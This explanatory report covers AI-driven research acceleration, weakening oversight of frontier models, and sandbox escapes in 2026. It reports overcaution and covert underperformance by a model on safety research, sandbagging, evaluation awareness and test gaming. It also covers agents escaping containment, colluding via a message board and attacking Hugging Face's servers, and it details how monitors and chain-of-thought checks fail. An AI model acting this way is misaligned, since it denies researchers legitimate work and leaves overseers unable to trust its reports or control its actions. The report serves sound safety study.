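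The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. The range of 2.5 to 3 in the first step assumes that software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. The table applies the same assumption to the rest of METR's range and leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 2.6 times |
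| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The estimate also depends heavily on labour's share of software progress. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5. If it were one-third, the range would rise to between 8 and 27. If Anthropic has expanded its compute for experiments faster than before, a smaller contribution from AI would be enough to explain the progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments.

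Cotra points out that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, so the agreement adds little support. Under a simple model, doubling the pace of AI development would require ten times as much labour, and nobody has directly measured such an increase.

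### Two years of progress in one

In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not process photos. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a Slack-style messaging app. Rodriguez uses this comparison to show how much can change in two years at the old pace. At double that pace, the same amount of change would take one year.

The table starts in October 2026 and shows when Anthropic would reach the level it would have reached in October 2028 at its old pace. It includes the 1.4-times speedup that Lorica gives for an analysis that also covers other developers' models.

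| Pace relative to the old rate | Time needed for two years of progress | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 months | April 2028 |
| 1.4 times | 17 months | March 2028 |
| 2 times | 12 months | October 2027 |
| 3 times | 8 months | June 2027 |

These dates assume the new pace holds steady. Halving the wait implied by the fastest doubling times for METR's time horizon could count part of the acceleration twice, because those trends include recent models and may already reflect it.

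If the pace keeps rising, the expected dates move even closer. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi reports that Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI leads, expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both projections assume that the gains from automation will continue to outweigh the drag from limited compute and from new ideas getting harder to find. METR's failure to find a bottleneck supports that assumption only weakly, because METR often changed its view of what the bottlenecks were.

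### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

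Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. The threshold is therefore a deadline for better safeguards, and neither measure slows the research.

METR (2026) had already doubted Anthropic's judgement on this risk in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without automating all of it.

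In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

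Anthropic's own estimates then rose towards the threshold. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7 times. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on comparing METR's assessment with the policy.

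Whether she is right depends partly on the comparison period. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubled pace, which makes the threshold easier to meet. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

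The dispute shows a weakness in any threshold based on a rate of progress. Analysts need months of scores to tell a faster trend from a single good model, so they may not confirm that a company has crossed the threshold until well after it has. If Anthropic's models did cross it by July, the deadline for the new safeguards passed before the company recognised that they had crossed it.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, High meant that a model helped every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level, Critical, meant fully automated AI research, or improvements arriving, for several months running, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. By that definition, a High rating means substantial help with research, well short of recursive self-improvement.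 Because the two companies define their levels differently, OpenAI's rating doesn't independently confirm that progress has doubled.

### The evidence against a large speed-up

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to dispute. METR distrusts Anthropic's Slack polls because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Respondents to a separate METR survey (2026) reported working a median of 3 times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because AI helps most with tasks that people would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR also suspected that the answers were too high.

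Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos made its staff 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the natural reading of this claim to be that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could do four hours of work in each hour. The post calls this very unlikely and adds that believing it would radically shorten the author's forecasts. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses the same notion of a speed-up, so anyone who accepts that estimate has to explain how such a large gain appeared within months.

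Counts of code don't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that this code was as good and as concise as code written before 2025, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. But AI systems may well write longer code for the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

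OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests a smaller gain. It describes a survey that asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This is far below tenfold, especially since Cotra considers a researcher who works ten times as fast more valuable than ten researchers. The survey may understate the gain if people are reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than OpenAI's. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that Cotra's figure applies across the industry.

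OpenAI also tracks how often agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

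Naam takes such figures, and similar data from Google, as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real research. METR accepts much of this, and the doubled pace it reports applies only to well-specified tasks. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, since the company hasn't released anything as detailed. AI assistance could also be speeding up research a lot even if what agents finish alone is growing slowly.

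The Redwood post and METR's survey both predate the November assessment and concern earlier models. The assessment largely answers the narrower claim that Anthropic's progress hasn't accelerated at all, since that claim depended on leaving out the unreleased models. It doesn't answer the doubts about self-reports, which METR shares. It also doesn't answer Naam's newer objection, because nobody has shown that an index of checkable tasks tracks the whole of AI research.

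Some new algorithms give large gains only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Some apparent software progress would then depend on hardware growth, and an AI system that improved its own software on a fixed stock of chips would gain less than past trends suggest. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. He can't confirm this from outside the companies, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

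## Whether reading a model's reasoning and testing its behaviour will stay reliable

When development speeds up, companies have less time to check each new model, so what each check can reveal matters more. Overseers of agents rely mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works and on testing its behaviour before release. In 2026 these methods still caught most blatant misbehaviour, but both became noticeably less reliable within a few months. OpenAI found that one of its models did less than it could on safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

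### What overseers can look at

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things overseers can examine: a system's actions, its chain of thought, its internal activations and the messages it exchanges with other systems. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.) Each is informative only while the system has a particular property.

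A model's actions are the easiest thing to record. A company can log every command its coding agent runs and every file it changes. The log is enough to catch an action that looks harmful, such as deleting a customer database. But a badly written test could be sabotage or an honest mistake, and the log would look the same in both cases.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers or acts. Readers can use it to tell sabotage from a mistake because it sometimes contains the reason for an action. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it has to write out intermediate steps when a problem needs more computation than that, much as people use scratch paper for long division. On easier problems the model may still write its reasons down, but it doesn't need to. Monitorability, meaning how reliably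 an observer can detect misbehaviour from a system's reasoning and actions, therefore depends on the model needing to reason in readable text, or at least continuing to do so.

Overseers can use a linear probe to look for deception in a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes its input. They record the activations *a* on examples of deceptive and honest answers, then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is high for the deceptive ones. This doesn't require the model to write anything, but it works only if deception leaves a consistent pattern in the activations and the examples resemble the deception overseers want to detect.

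The messages agents send each other and the notes they keep for later use are readable as long as agents write them in ordinary language.

Developers also use honeypots, which are staged situations that would give a misaligned model an opportunity to misbehave. These tests are useful only if the model fails to recognise them, or behaves the same way when it does.

Agents are in some respects easier to monitor than people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that logs, chains of thought and activations make AI work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Agents can also be monitored constantly, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable for human staff. A company that replaces an engineer with an agent may therefore gain oversight at first, and keep it as long as the records stay informative.

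### The forecast in *Loss of Oversight*

In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI examined how long reading a model's reasoning and testing its behaviour will stay reliable. They reviewed the research literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities.

They think existing techniques largely work on today's systems and that developers could still get more out of them. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible". But models only happen to have readable reasoning and a poor ability to recognise tests. Developers did not build in these properties for oversight, and could remove them by accident while trying to improve something else.

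The team identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text. They might keep learning between sessions, so the model in use would differ somewhat from the one developers tested. Some changes could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on.

Taylor and colleagues rated each of these pathways for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI takes over AI research completely. They described it with terms from a standard British government scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and a problem with the top rating would badly compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

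They are more confident about the overall direction than about any single pathway, which is reasonable because there are so many pathways. If five independent problems each had a 20% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurred would be about one in three. These pathways aren't independent, and some would do little damage, but oversight will stay as reliable as it is now only if developers avoid or fix all the serious ones.

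The ratings don't cover the period after AI has fully automated AI research, or systems far beyond human ability. Todd thinks it plausible that Anthropic's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. If that happens, the ratings will stop applying before 2028 begins and will have covered only the easier part of the problem.

The experts disagreed on several points that determine how bad the losses would be, including whether developers will move to architectures in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state. If they do, there will be no chain of thought to use as evidence. Economic incentives could favour either approach, because hidden reasoning might be more efficient but readable reasoning helps developers find faults.

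They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough if developers added safeguards that block or undo suspicious steps. If so, a company could tolerate a model whose reasoning it can't read; otherwise, it would need strong evidence before release that the model is aligned. Taylor's summary treats monitoring actions as a minimum that isn't enough on its own.

Another dispute concerned honeypot tests. A model that misbehaves in one has at least shown that it can, while a model that behaves well may have recognised the test, so by this reasoning a failure should be stronger evidence than a pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released four months after the report, shows that even failures can be hard to interpret.

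### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Tests would then show a rate of 1%. Developers could tolerate that error if all tests were equally easy to recognise, but tests for the worst behaviour are probably easier to recognise than others. A scenario with an unguarded password and an easy escape route, for example, is more obviously staged than a routine bug fix. Tests for the worst behaviour are therefore likely to lose the most value.

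In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the training greatly reduced but did not eliminate this behaviour, and that the models recognised alignment tests and changed their behaviour in response. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests. Taylor cites the study as one of two cases in which models' gaming of evaluations already threatens the validity of alignment audits.

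Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. With both models at the same reasoning setting, Apollo found written signs of evaluation awareness in 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5 and 41.1% from Astra. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Astra otherwise rarely misbehaved in tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra recognised so many of the tests as tests and Apollo had only three days to study it.

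OpenAI has a better argument from its own data. It replayed 54,218 real tasks that employees had given its coding agent in simulation and counted serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also gave a judge model pairs of records, one real and one from Astra's simulated runs, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

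This makes it less likely that recognition explains the whole improvement. But the check can remove only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

In a staged test, OpenAI gave the models Sol and Astra extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that this result is weak evidence that Astra is aligned, because an unaligned model could also pass such a test.

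UK AISI's test simulated a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though no real system was reachable. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. But UK AISI also notes that models from other companies had acted out of bounds after wrongly concluding that a real environment was simulated.

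Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Developers can't correct for this by simply discounting the results, because they don't know whether a given test makes the model look better or worse.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Zvi quotes. He concludes that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. It is fairly clear that awareness is growing, but two releases are too few to show how fast.

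### How much a model's reasoning still reveals

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did, such as whether it cheated. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning, its actions, or both. The monitor's score rises with the share of misbehaviour it catches and the share of innocent runs it clears, so it can't score well by flagging everything.

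Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only its reasoning, and generally also when the monitor saw everything. OpenAI did not ask the model to hide anything in these tests. Astra scored lower mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Where Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed, except in two sets of tasks. In one of them, on health questions, a planted hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them without the hint.

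Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI's analysis found that greater openness explained only part of the improvement. Astra was more open about what had influenced its answers in two sets of tasks. In another, it scored better only because it concealed a violation less skilfully than Sol, and some of the other gains came from quirks of the scoring.

The sharpest changes between generations were in two abilities that make reasoning less trustworthy.

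| What the test measured | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over its own reasoning text (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over its own reasoning text (UK AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows show how often a model obeyed harmless instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. Overseers want a low score because if a model can't shape its reasoning even when asked, they have grounds to believe that the reasoning they read is what the model used. A score of 61% or 93% removes most of that assurance, although models still had less control over long stretches of reasoning.

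The last row gives the model's time horizon on competition mathematics when it must answer immediately, without writing anything first. This measures how much reasoning the model can do that nobody can read. The horizon grew more than eightfold in one generation, and another increase of that size would take it past four hours. UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. It also did not test whether Astra can evade monitors, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

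OpenAI doesn't know why the model's control over its reasoning rose so much. This control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its chain of thought, and quite confident that a change of architecture didn't cause the rise. The experts' argument about hidden-reasoning architectures may matter less than it seemed to in May, because a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down even if developers keep the kind of system they have.

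Outside overseers often see only summaries of a model's reasoning, so they have less to examine than OpenAI does. In UK AISI's tests on long simulated security tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. Astra's full reasoning was usually understandable, but it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more unclear phrases.

### The safety research that Astra quietly left undone

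On 20 August 2026, two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI first noticed that when its own researchers used Astra on safety tasks, it was adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project, a study of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly in September that he was "very worried" about this behaviour.

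OpenAI published a study on 4 November that used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They marked the work against a list of items that the model couldn't see. According to the passages Zvi quotes, Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it didn't. Sol showed almost no difference.

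In most of the sessions researchers complained about, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then tried to measure how much of the experimental gap the written reasoning could explain. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the gap that remained after each exclusion.

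| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked for stated intentions to withhold help would have accounted for 0.3 of a point of the gap. Removing the runs that expressed doubt eliminated most of the gap, so doubt was a clue, but it would be a poor trigger for an alarm. In everyday use at OpenAI, 7.9% of Astra's chains of thought on safety-related tasks expressed ethical doubt, while only 0.25% of safety requests showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. An alarm triggered by doubt would go off about 30 times as often as one triggered by a stated decision, and nobody knows how many of the extra alarms would be genuine.

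"Sabotage" is probably the wrong word for what Astra did. Williams said after the study that OpenAI had no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and that a simpler explanation was that it treats safety research tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. Much safety research resembles misuse, because researchers try to break safeguards or train models to misbehave. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with excessive caution. During reinforcement learning the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points, and one of the automated graders OpenAI used in training tended to score covert underperformance higher than refusing or doing the work. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was the cause.

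The gap is more certain than the absence of a strategic motive. OpenAI searched many chains of thought for signs that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment or deliberately obstructing safety work, and found none. But the chains of thought had also failed to reveal most of the underperformance, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI does not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

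When an agent doesn't try hard, it does damage whatever the cause, because researchers may conclude that a safety technique doesn't work. Neel Nanda, a researcher whom Zvi quotes, argues that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

People discovered the problem because their projects stalled and another model, Sol, did better. A controlled experiment then confirmed it. Behavioural testing succeeded here, but it depended on having Sol for comparison. If every available model had the same fault, people would assume that a stalled project was difficult.

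### What monitors still catch

Less readable reasoning does not by itself make a model uncontrollable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the company's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it would do so unasked. Most of OpenAI's alignment tests favour Astra over Sol on unprompted evasion.

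Three of the findings don't fit that description. Astra's monitorability fell in ordinary tests that gave it no instruction to hide. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target, merely mentioning that a monitor would read its reasoning lowered the share of attacks the monitor caught. The underperformance on safety research appeared in employees' daily work.

A model's actions remain very informative when the harm is conspicuous. In the forbidden-target test, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. In a test of covert sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that also saw both. When OpenAI gave Astra a secret maths problem hard enough to need written reasoning, the monitor always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. *GPT-6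 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes this, arguing that OpenAI's evidence doesn't justify so firm a claim about what the model cannot do. The result does show that Astra failed in the cases OpenAI tried. But monitoring written reasoning offers less protection as models become able to do more tasks without it.

The monitoring system OpenAI actually runs did somewhat worse than the sensitive one. Astra had some success at sabotage without triggering the top-priority alert, which pages the security team. This is partly because a more sensitive monitor can raise more false alarms, and people have limited attention for them. Suppose all 34 of Astra's serious flags in the simulation of employees' tasks were genuine. A more sensitive monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of the other tasks would add about 540 false alarms, or 16 for every real case.

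Monitoring has also worked outside the laboratory. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

Monitors do worst at catching sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told both models to get questions wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging and less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also saw the actions, caught almost none from either model. On coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging even when OpenAI hadn't asked the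 model to hide it, and 2.1% when OpenAI had. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one, so watching actions doesn't help much.

The loss of readability therefore weakens some arguments for safety more than others. A control argument about a customer database can still hold, because a monitor can detect an attempt to delete the database. An inability argument is more vulnerable, because a failed task is little evidence of inability if the model could have failed on purpose without anyone noticing. Trust arguments are also weakened, because they rely on tests the model may recognise and reasoning it may not write down. This is a problem for OpenAI, which calls the model's underlying alignment its main protection and monitoring an additional layer.

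Other sources of evidence may make up some of the loss. OpenAI is exploring activation monitoring and confessions, in which a model learns to report its own misbehaviour. According to Taylor, simple probes are just entering practical use, more advanced ways of reading activations are too immature for broad safety-critical work, and most honesty training is at an early stage. Many of the experts thought honesty training could become central with enough effort. The experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. Covert underperformance appeared in a model that OpenAI had trained heavily for alignment, which is a discouraging precedent.

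The decline may also be partly reversible. OpenAI is studying whether future training runs can undo the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning. In the underperformance study, the gap between safety and capabilities tasks disappeared when researchers removed the effect of one training dataset from the finished model, although they couldn't say exactly why.

In September OpenAI said it would not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations, but it did not say where the limit lies. Zvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI expects that if future generations show similar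 declines, it will soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. At the current pace of two releases in under three months, many more generations could appear before 2028.

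## Whether sealed environments can contain more capable agents

Overseers can limit what a system can reach even when they can no longer tell what it is thinking. Containment doesn't depend on a model writing down its reasoning or failing to recognise a test, so it becomes more attractive as those kinds of evidence get less reliable. But in July 2026 it failed at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have caught the agents, but wasn't using them in that environment. It is less clear that such safeguards will work in 2028, because models are quickly getting better at finding flaws in software and most agents are useful only outside a sealed environment.

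### What containment promises

An AI system running on a computer in a locked room, with no connection to anything else, couldn't delete a file on any other machine, even if it were hostile and far cleverer than its developers. The developers wouldn't have to trust or understand the system, but they would have to be right that the computer was isolated.

A sealed environment is usually a sandbox, a virtual computer that runs a model's commands without letting them affect other machines. The first weak point of containment is that sandboxes are software, so they may have wrong settings or flaws that nobody has found yet.

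Useful agents also need access. A company's bug-fixing agent, for example, has to read the company's code, install software and log in to some servers, and each of these permissions is an opening that the company has made on purpose. Even an otherwise sealed system has one opening, its output, because there is no reason to run it unless somebody reads the results and acts on them.

The two weaknesses make each other worse, since every opening needs more software, which can have its own errors. The agents in OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. The software behind this opening contained flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about.

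### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

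| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices late in the month. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator control of it and takes it offline. |
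| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It stops the evaluation and connects it to the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

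Agents had therefore been reaching the internet on and off for nearly eight weeks. The alert that exposed them came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. It was written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the new message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

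The team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. It had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse and used AI agents for much of the reading. It describes these agents as often unreliable, so its counts are approximate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the team says the report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The incident began with broken tasks. No OpenAI model had previously produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, seems to have been an attempt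 to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. OpenAI describes one that stopped because the action was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently made the agents somewhat restrained, but hundreds still took part.

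According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, and complained that the models' safety filters interfered.

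OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions, automatic review of actions and misuse filters that it applies to its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its product instructions and agent software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

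The second claim is slightly generous to OpenAI because it refers to the monitoring in late August, after the company had studied this incident for weeks and made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Monitoring also works only if someone acts on the alerts. Staff had seen warning signs in May and again on 27 June, but the evaluation continued.

### Other incidents, and whether shutdown worked

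Agents from Anthropic and Meta have also got out, as OpenAI's did. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places where they shouldn't have been (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

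OpenAI's next well-documented failure, on 20 September, was much smaller. An agent reached an outside chatbot during training after a configuration error gave it limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it contained the incident.

In both cases the agents stopped once people shut them down, but it took time to decide to do so and to find everything that had to stop. In July, OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the alert of the 19th. It reported on the 23rd that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but then discovered another version still running and shut it down on the 29th.

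In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Since August, OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts has been that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert didn't count as one of the most severe, or the response was slow. OpenAI wants severe cases eventually to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

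Noticing an escape in minutes rather than weeks is a real improvement, although one agent talking to a chatbot is a much easier case than 700 agents attacking a company. A delay of two and a half hours also becomes more harmful as agents get faster. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

### Who or what was at fault

OpenAI first treated the July incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it now attributes the break-in to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Cotra went further in the subtitle of a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

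The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The panel is more worried that today's training can give agents aims nobody intended, leading them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. If so, better security would contain the agents but would not remove their reason for trying to get out.

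According to Common Dreams, the panel's brief identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response in the same incident. It recommends combining several layers of protection, including activity logs, behaviour monitoring, emergency shutdown and tighter limits on tools, Digital Trends reports. The panel also says that a local failure could spread across national borders, which would make AI safety partly a matter of collective security.

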